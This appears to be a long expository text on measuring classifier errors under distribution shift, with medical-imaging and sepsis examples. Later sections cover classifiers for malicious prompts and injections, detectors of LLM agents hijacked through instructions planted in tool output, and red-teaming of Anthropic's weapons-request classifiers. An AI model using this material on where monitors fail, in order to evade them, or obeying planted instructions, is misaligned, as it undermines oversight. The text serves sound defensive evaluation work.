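Reviewers would get two and a half times as many false alarms after the rise, and the classifier would miss more than twice as many positives after an equal fall. Evaluators who calculated only AUROC would not notice either problem.

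A change of scanner can make a classifier's threshold unsuitable. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find breast cancer and set its threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. When they applied it to images from three other manufacturers' scanners, AUROC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. On one scanner, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.295, where a classifier that ignored the images would get 1. The sum rose to 1.651 after the researchers realigned the scores, so the network could still separate most cancers from healthy tissue on that scanner, but its threshold had been in the wrong place.

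Upgrading the software on imaging equipment can change how often a classifier flags cases. When a Scottish breast-screening service upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the monthly share of women that a commercial AI program would have recalled for more tests rose from 8–13% to 24–39%. Neither the program nor its threshold had changed, and the human readers' recall rate stayed about the same.

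*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a milder case from live use at two NHS screening services. The researchers set the AI's thresholds from historical data. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. This was more than the researchers had aimed for, so they reset the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. AUROC was 0.98 in live use, the same as in the earlier test on stored images.

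Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately also helps identify what went wrong. If one rises while the other falls, the classifier may be ranking cases as well as before, and a new threshold could restore the balance. If one falls and the other doesn't rise, the classifier separates the classes less well, and no threshold can restore both old rates.

### Leaving out whole groups

A developer with data from ten hospitals can train a classifier on nine, set its threshold using cases from the same nine, and test it on the tenth. Repeating this with each hospital left out in turn gives a sensitivity and a specificity for each hospital. The same method works with scanners, datasets or kinds of attack in place of hospitals. To test for changes over time, developers can train on earlier cases and test on later ones. If the classifier already exists, evaluators can test it on several external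 test sets without retraining it.

Evaluators should leave out of training the kinds of groups that will be new in use. A hospital chain that plans to install the classifier at new sites should leave out sites, but if it only expects new machines at its existing sites, leaving out machines is more informative. Evaluators should report results for every group, since an average can hide the classifier's failure at one hospital or on a dangerous subtype.

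Evaluators sometimes choose a new threshold for each left-out group. This measures how well the classifier could work after local adjustment, which usually requires labelled local cases. It is a useful second result, but it doesn't predict how well the classifier will work at a new site before that adjustment.

### How much performance falls at new hospitals

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested diagnostic algorithms on both internal and external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. Performance dropped by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

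Even if moving to a new hospital had no effect on performance, about half of the algorithms would score lower there by chance. The large drops are therefore stronger evidence than the 81%, although chance contributes to them too, because the external datasets were typically small. Publication bias may hide other drops, if researchers are less likely to publish a model that failed elsewhere. Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with the size of the drop, so developers can't use their study's design to predict how their algorithm will do at a new hospital.

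A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller drops in AUROC, with a median of about 0.03 across six studies from 2022 to 2025. One of the six tested a model that detects broken necks on CT scans. In a group of older trauma patients, the model's sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% in internal testing, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Five times as many patients without a broken neck would get a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.5%, precision would fall from 6.6% to 1.4%.

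The external test had only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so a 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 55% to 82%, still well below 94%. Suleman and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias because of how it selected patients, which may account for some of the drop.

Sensitivity can fall just as far. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial program for the same task caught about 90% of neck fractures in one large study and about 55% in a later evaluation in practice.

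Even an average over many external tests is a poor guide to how a model will perform at the next hospital. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of models that predict whether treatment before surgery has removed all of a patient's cancer. Average sensitivity was 77% in internal tests and 73% in external ones, and average specificity was 82% and 83%. These figures suggest that, on average, the models perform about as well in new settings. The researchers also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the true rate would fall in a similar new study.

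| | Internal tests | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, average | 77% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, 95% prediction interval | 57% to 89% | 34% to 93% |
| Specificity, average | 82% | 83% |
| Specificity, 95% prediction interval | 60% to 93% | 36% to 98% |

The external intervals are so wide that almost any result is possible at a new hospital. The 16 external datasets had only 777 patients in total and were used to test different models, so the intervals don't describe how much one model's results vary between hospitals. Li and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

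Performance can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the original dataset and 0.67 on a second, generally newer set of 5,893 patients from the same institution. Changes over time in the disease, the patients or the equipment may not explain the drop, because the collection periods overlapped and earlier work had failed to explain it by age, sex, vaccination, severity, equipment or date.

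The researchers then retrained the network 200 times, each time on a different random sample of the original training patients. Average AUROC was 0.71 on the original test set and 0.66 on the second set. The best of the 200 networks reached 0.73, below the original 0.76. About half of the apparent drop therefore seems to come from a lucky first result. The remaining gap of 0.05 is unexplained. Developers who want to measure a drop should first repeat the internal test with several random splits. Otherwise, they may attribute the whole drop to the new setting when part of it comes from a lucky first result.

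### Leaving out datasets of malicious prompts

Developers of classifiers for malicious prompts often combine many public datasets, then train and test on random parts of the mixture. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this overstates a classifier's performance, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts, 47% of the total, included plain requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material a language model will read, such as an email). The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that classify a prompt from the internal activity it produces in a language model.

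With random splits, a probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and combined the results, AUROC fell to 0.912. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

The errors at a fixed threshold of 50% are more informative than the AUROC. The table shows how many prompts the Llama probe flagged in some of the single-class datasets, when that dataset was left out of its training.

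| Left-out dataset | Contents | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 17.4% |
| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 2.0% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0.4% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe's detection rate was more than twice as high on one as on the other. The probe flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. A company that screened its staff's email with this probe could not learn about this difference from the random split.

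Results for one language model don't carry over to another. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of the InjecAgent attacks, although its AUROC with random splits was 0.998.

The combined AUROC of 0.912 is harder to interpret than these error rates. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and 11 of the 17 datasets in this test (two of the 18 were merged) contain only one class. The AUROC therefore mostly compares positives scored by one probe with negatives scored by another. If one probe tends to score higher than another, the combined AUROC can fall even when each ranks its own cases well. The best threshold varied widely between probes, so some of the gap probably comes from unstable thresholds and the rest from poor ranking.

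When a dataset contains only one class, a classifier can also get the answer by recognising the source, a shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the same kind of internal activity was right 89% of the time. But Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the signals that best identified the dataset slightly reduced overall accuracy. It raised detection of LLMail attacks by 21 percentage points and lowered detection of InjecAgent attacks by 34, which suggests that the signals for source and danger overlap.

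Leaving out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out only AdvBench or only HarmBench, the probe caught 71% of harmful requests overall. With both left out, it caught 45%. The 45% figure is a better guide to performance on a kind of request that no training dataset covers. Neither figure applies to attackers who study the classifier and adapt to it.

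### Detectors of hijacked agents

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested one set of classifiers with rare positives and under several kinds of appearance shift. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker can redirect the agent by planting instructions in what a tool returns. A detector reads the record of the agent's tool calls and flags sessions that look hijacked.

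The researchers first audited 11 published evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that contained both classes, the share of positive cases ranged from 16% to 86%. No evaluation varied that share, and six included no test on a second benchmark or source. The audit wasn't a systematic search, so it may have missed other evaluations.

They then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial sessions in which agents use 103 tools across five domains, such as banking and email. They set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released set of instructions for a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It needs no training and has its own rule for raising an alarm. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked.

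| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: number of calls, length of outputs and similar | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined: behaviour and which tools the agent called | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence: behaviour and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Text: every word in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 negatives | at least 77% |
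| AlignmentCheck, run on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the combined detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every hijacked session it caught. At a base rate of 0.5%, its precision would be about 2%.

Precision also depends on which negatives are in the test set. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision at a 2% attack rate is therefore 11.7% if every negative is ordinary and 3.9% if every negative is hard. The 7.6% in the table comes from a test set where 27% of the negatives were hard.

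**New tools.** When the researchers left out whole tasks, no detector's AUROC changed by more than chance could explain, because the new tasks used the same tools as the old ones. New tools hurt performance much more. To isolate this effect, the researchers hid the names of some or all of the tools at test time and kept everything else the same.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
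|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors reverses. A developer who chose the sequence detector based on the standard test would have chosen the worst of the three for an organisation with its own tools. The advantage of knowing the tools was already gone when about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools.

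Abbasi and colleagues traced the reversal to the code that the sequence detector uses for unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the detector never learned a useful value for that code. They retrained the detector with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by the code. When every tool was unknown, the retrained detector had an AUROC of 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Retraining did not worsen its performance on the standard test. The behaviour detector still ranked sessions better than the retrained detector when every tool was unknown.

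This remedy doesn't solve the threshold problem in general. Another detector used a standard language encoder to represent the text of each step, so it could handle unfamiliar tool names. When the researchers left out the email domain, this detector's AUROC was 0.950, but it caught only 62% of the attacks at the frozen threshold. In the banking domain, AUROC was 0.917 and the detector caught 35%. In the web domain, the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

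Finally, the researchers applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded sessions of real language models. Every detector's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the benign sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

A result at chance level could mean that the detector learned nothing transferable, or that the second benchmark is impossible for a detector of this kind. Any claim that a classifier fails to transfer therefore needs a control that tests the second explanation. The researchers trained the same kinds of detector on the second benchmark, AgentDojo, and tested them on new tasks from it. AUROC ranged from 0.741 for the behaviour detector to 0.996 for the text detector, so the task was possible, at least for the stronger detectors.

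The text detector was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but useless when tested on a different one. In AgentDrift, each type of session came from its own template, and the word "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions but under 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no benign ones. A rule that checked only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. High scores on either benchmark may therefore reflect how its makers produced the data.

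AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, had an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be somewhat optimistic because its makers had already evaluated it on AgentDojo. Even so, at a 2% attack rate its precision on AgentDojo was only 9.6% with Llama, compared with 32% with Claude. With Claude on AgentDrift, precision fell to 5.4%, so a monitor's precision on one benchmark can differ from its precision on another by a factor of about six.

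The evidence for the reversal is narrower than the evidence about thresholds and transfer. AgentDrift is artificial, and its domains share no tools, which is an extreme case. In a similar test on the recorded AgentDojo sessions, the combined detector didn't consistently fall behind the behaviour detector. The two benchmarks also differ in many ways, including what counts as a hijacked session, so we can't tell which difference caused the failure to transfer.

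### Telling the shifts apart without labels

Evaluators who have many new cases but no labels for them can still compare the classifier's scores on those cases with its scores in the original test. If the scores have risen, the cause could be a higher share of positives or a new scanner, and correcting for the wrong cause can do harm.

Suppose a new scanner doubles the invented classifier's false-positive rate to 10%, while the base rate stays at 0.5%. The classifier now flags 10.4% of cases. An evaluator who attributes the increase to the base rate would apply the Rogan–Gladen formula and estimate a base rate of 6.4%. Adjusting the scores to that estimate would multiply every case's odds by about 13, even though the base rate has not changed.

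It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and correct away a real change in the base rate. Roschewitz and colleagues realigned mammogram scores from a new scanner to match the old distribution, a method that needs only about 250 unlabelled patients from the new scanner. But if cancer has become more common, the scores should be higher, and realignment would push some of the additional cancers below the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues similarly reset thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the old rate of alarms. The combined detector then raised fewer false alarms, but the sequence detector would have caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

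Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a procedure to tell the causes apart. It compares the new images with a reference set from the original validation in two ways. One test compares the classifier's scores. The other compares general features of the images, such as texture and shape, which come from a separate network trained without any disease labels. The procedure then works as follows:

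1. If neither test finds a significant difference, it reports no shift.
2. Otherwise, it estimates the new base rate from the scores and resamples the reference set to match.
3. If the image features no longer differ, it attributes the whole change to the base rate.
4. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. It then compares the scores again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports both kinds of shift, and otherwise only a change in the images.

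Both tests are necessary because each often misses changes that the other detects. The test on the scores detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women in the chest X-rays, and the test on the image features detected fewer than half of the base-rate shifts.

The researchers simulated shifts by resampling X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 new images, the procedure correctly identified 85% of base-rate shifts and 89% of changes in scanner or imaging site. With 1,000, it identified 95% of base-rate shifts and 85% of the cases where both the base rate and the scanner or site had changed. When nothing had changed, its false-alarm rate was usually about 5%, which is the rate the tests are designed to have.

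These results don't extend to very rare positives. If the base rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the invented classifier flags 5.85% of cases instead of 5.43%. In a sample of 1,000, that is about four more flags, well within chance variation. Evaluators would need about 23,000 new cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change by counting flags, even if they knew the old flag rate exactly. A rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.43% would produce the same number of flags.

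A change confined to the positives is even harder to see. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, as in the first section's example, the share of flagged cases drops only from 5.43% to 5.20%, because the negatives, which make up 99.5% of the stream, have not changed.

Annotation shift, as when a company forbids a kind of request that it used to allow, can leave no trace in unlabelled cases, so the procedure can miss it. The procedure can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, since a significant difference between two sets of images doesn't mean that the classifier makes more mistakes on the second. When the images have changed, Roschewitz and colleagues point out, the procedure can't show whether the scanner or the patients caused the change. To learn how the error rates have changed, someone has to label new cases, including some that the classifier didn't flag.

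## Measuring errors in real use

Evaluators can start collecting evidence from live cases before anyone relies on the classifier. False alarms are fairly easy to count because they are all among the flagged cases. Misses are harder to count because they are scattered through the much larger number of unflagged cases, which nobody has a reason to look at.

### Silent running

In a silent run, which engineers call shadow mode, a classifier scores live cases but the people who handle them don't see the results. The results can't affect anyone, so an organisation can try out a classifier at little risk. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that ran this way in the NHS. Because the run was silent, hospital governance teams could approve the trial as a service evaluation.

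*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that predicts from ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys which infants will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random held-out split but 0.50 on 523 kidneys scanned at ordinary clinic visits over five months. The network flagged every one of those 523 kidneys.

The main cause of the lower performance was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and when the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, AUROC rose to 0.84. The clinic's patients were also younger than those in the training data, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but giving the network each patient's age and kidney side barely helped. The researchers had found the file-format fix using the silent-run cases, so they needed new cases to test it. In a second silent run, after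 retraining, AUROC was 0.92.

The clinic could have noticed this failure without labelling any images, because the network flagged 100% of kidneys there. On images like the original ones, it would have flagged about 40%.

Most silent runs find smaller problems. *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models on live hospital records, silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on stored records. One likely reason is that some information in a hospital's data warehouse isn't available when the model has to make its prediction. A test on stored records can't reveal this, so the developers recommend using silent-run results to decide whether to deploy a model.

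A silent run measures the flag rate precisely. At a base rate of 0.5%, the invented classifier flags 5.43% of cases, and a million cases are enough to measure this to within about 0.05 percentage points. Every false alarm is a flag, so the flag rate also limits how many false alarms there can be. Even without labels, evaluators would know that at most 5.43% of cases are false alarms (the true figure is 4.98%).

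The flag rate doesn't give a similar limit for misses. If the invented classifier caught none of the positives, it would still flag about 4.98% of cases. To estimate its sensitivity, someone has to find positives it didn't flag.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review of silent trials in medicine. The review found huge differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured, and no clear guidelines. A published claim that a classifier passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the researchers state how they labelled the unflagged cases.

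### Reviewing cases that nobody flagged

The simplest way to find misses is to regularly review a random sample of unflagged cases. At a base rate of 0.5%, about one in 1,900 of the invented classifier's unflagged cases is a miss. A team that reviews 200 a week will review 10,400 in a year and find about five misses. If it finds exactly five, the 95% interval for the classifier's sensitivity runs from about 81% to 97%.

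At a base rate of 0.05%, the same team has a 58% chance of finding no misses all year. If it finds none, it can conclude only that sensitivity is probably above 62%. Stratified sampling with a second model can sometimes help.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Because real misses are so rare, most apparent misses may be label errors, so each needs a second review. Reviewers may also overlook real misses, and a team can measure how often they do by mixing known positives into the sample. It should also include some flagged cases, without marking them as flagged, so that reviewers don't assume everything they see is harmless.

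Some misses become known without a review, because the patient falls ill or a customer reports a fraud. Waiting for these outcomes can give a very different result from counting only the positives found at the time. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* followed women for two years after 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark. Of their 2,033 breast cancers, 27.4% were interval cancers, which were found after a screening that hadn't detected them.

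The researchers compared an AI system with the radiologists who read each mammogram first. They set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the radiologists'.

| | AI | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 1,166 of about 1,476 (79%) | 1,252 of about 1,476 (85%) |
| Interval cancers | 126 of about 557 (23%) | 39 of about 557 (7%) |
| All cancers | 1,292 of 2,033 (64%) | 1,291 of 2,033 (64%) |

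Without follow-up, the AI would have looked clearly worse than the radiologists. Radiologists noticed most of the cancers found at screening, so a test that uses only those cancers favours radiologists. The same bias favours an existing classifier over a new one whenever the labels come from cases the existing classifier flagged.

### When acting on a flag changes the label

Once people act on a classifier's flags, they can change the outcomes that evaluators later use as labels. This mainly affects classifiers that predict preventable events. A biopsy doesn't change whether a mammogram showed cancer, but early treatment can prevent a predicted complication. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to its warning with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood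 pressure may never fall, and the correct warning counts as a false alarm.

Suppose the invented classifier predicts a preventable event with a base rate of 0.5%. Among 100,000 cases, it flags 450 of the 500 in which the event would occur without intervention. The table shows what evaluators would measure if staff prevented some of those 450 events.

| Flagged events prevented | Events recorded among flagged cases | Measured sensitivity | Measured precision |
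|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 90% | 8.3% |
| Half | 225 | 82% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 45 | 47% | 0.8% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. It does the most good in the last row, but evaluators who trusted the measured figures there might switch it off. The share of unflagged cases with an event stays at 0.05% because nobody acts on those cases.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting for this by estimating how many events the flags prevented and adding them back:

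sensitivity = 1 − missed events / (recorded events + prevented events).

In the last row, the model missed 50 of 500 events (95 recorded and 405 prevented), so its sensitivity was 90%. In the simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. When the model had raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and uncorrected precision by about 65%.

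The number of prevented events is hard to estimate. Evaluators need to know how well the treatment works in the patients who received it and account for every reason why doctors treat some patients and not others. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can confirm that evaluators have accounted for every reason. Their method also covers only classifiers that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts.

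Another option is to hide the flags for a random group of cases and measure the error rates there. This avoids having to estimate a treatment effect, but some people in that group will suffer harm that a flag could have prevented. If an organisation hides the flags for 5% of a million cases, the group will contain about 250 positives, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about four percentage points. The model would correctly flag about 225 of those people, but nobody would see the warnings. Ansari and colleagues note that hiding flags is especially hard to justify once doctors rely on the model as part of standard care. A silent run before deployment is less of a problem, because nobody loses a warning they would otherwise have had.

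Acting on flags can also make a harmful classifier look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that a patient won't survive an operation, so the surgeons don't operate and the patient dies. The outcome matches the prediction even if the operation would have succeeded. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause harm this way without its measured performance falling, and that a fall can be a sign of benefit. Good accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a predictive model helps people, unless there is a comparison group for whom the model wasn't used.

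Retraining on these altered outcomes can damage a good model. If staff prevent most flagged events, the warning signs will look harmless in the new training data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data may remove useful signals.

### Rare positives made by adversaries

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such requests are very rare, and the people who make them try to avoid detection. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms on ordinary traffic and measured misses by paying people to attack the classifiers.

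In one system, a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange using Claude's internal activity. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that needs more compute, and the system decides whether to refuse those using a weighted average of the two scores. Researchers ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

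Every false alarm is a flag, so at most 0.05% of that month's queries were false alarms, which puts specificity at 99.95% or higher. This is strong evidence because it comes from real users and doesn't depend on anyone's labels.

The flag rate doesn't measure how many flags were correct. Ten million queries would produce about 5,000 flags. If one query in 10,000 really sought help with such weapons and the system caught 90% of them, 18% of the flags would be correct. At a base rate of one in 100,000, only 1.8% would be correct. The flag rate could also be much higher for some users than the average. If chemists sent 1% of all queries and received every false alarm, the system could refuse up to 5% of their queries.

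The new refusal rate is almost eight times lower than the 0.38% reported in an earlier Anthropic paper, but most of that difference can't be due to the final design. Cunningham and colleagues also list a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers, and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs. A refusal rate also depends on the threshold, so it means little without evidence on misses at the same threshold.

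To find misses, the researchers paid people to attack the system. They estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, counted as a high-risk vulnerability because it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

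The result shows that the system has at least one serious weakness and that these participants rarely found one. It doesn't give a miss rate, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what real attackers would try. They also aren't independent, because people build on their earlier attempts, so the rule of three and the exact binomial interval don't apply. One success in 198,000 attempts also understates the risk, because an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it.

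The difference between the two systems' rates is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The new system had 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Even if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

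Results like these also depend on who the attackers are. The paid participants found no attack that got one of the intermediate systems to answer all the target questions. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. For a classifier with adversaries, evaluators should therefore report the attackers' skill, time and tools alongside the number of successes.

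### A randomised trial that counted misses

A Swedish trial measured misses without reviewing unflagged cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial's 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

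| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, defined here as cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are diagnosed whether or not the AI flagged the mammogram, so counting them doesn't depend on the AI or on which women had a biopsy after screening. Randomisation makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so a lower rate in one group suggests its screening missed fewer cancers.

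Fast-growing cancers can appear after a clear scan, so an interval cancer isn't always a mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into real misses, cases with minimal signs, and mammograms correctly read as normal. Randomisation should make cancers that follow a correctly read mammogram about equally common in both groups, so they add noise to the comparison without favouring either group.

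The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to show that AI didn't increase the rate by 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Even with about 53,000 women in each group, the difference was roughly 11 cancers. If the measured rates were the true ones, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

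The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. A later screening might have found some of the additional cancers, and others might never have caused harm. The interval-cancer rate is a stricter measure because finding harmless cancers doesn't lower it.

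Other results also favour the AI. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), though the researchers report these counts only descriptively. The trial is good evidence that radiologists with this software do at least about as well as two radiologists without it. It doesn't give the software's own error rates, because it measured the radiologists and software working together.

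### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals sometimes adopt a classifier long before anyone outside the company that made it has measured how often it misses cases. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. The company had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. An alert would have added little for the other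 660.

The two sets of results differ largely because of the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and counted its onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used clinical criteria for sepsis and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

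In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and admissions at four American health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients.

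| Range across the four systems | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but no single threshold suited all four. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale from 0 to 100. The results also leave out patients who had no blood count and developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

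Precision also depends on what counts as one case. In the table, each hospital visit counts as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers checked whether each high score came within four hours of sepsis, precision was only 2% to 4%. A nurse who has to respond to every high score would therefore face more false alarms than one who responds once per patient.

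Doctors' responses to alerts may have made the new version look better than it is. A case counted as sepsis in the study only if the patient had both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and that doctors had already been receiving alerts from the old version. Any remaining bias would favour the new version, since only its alerts reached doctors during the comparison. The improvement is probably too large for this bias to explain fully, but the study didn't test whether either version saves lives.

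By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Why recalls are a poor measure of accuracy

Medical device recalls can reveal failures after deployment. Two studies have compared American recalls of AI devices with the evidence manufacturers reported when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

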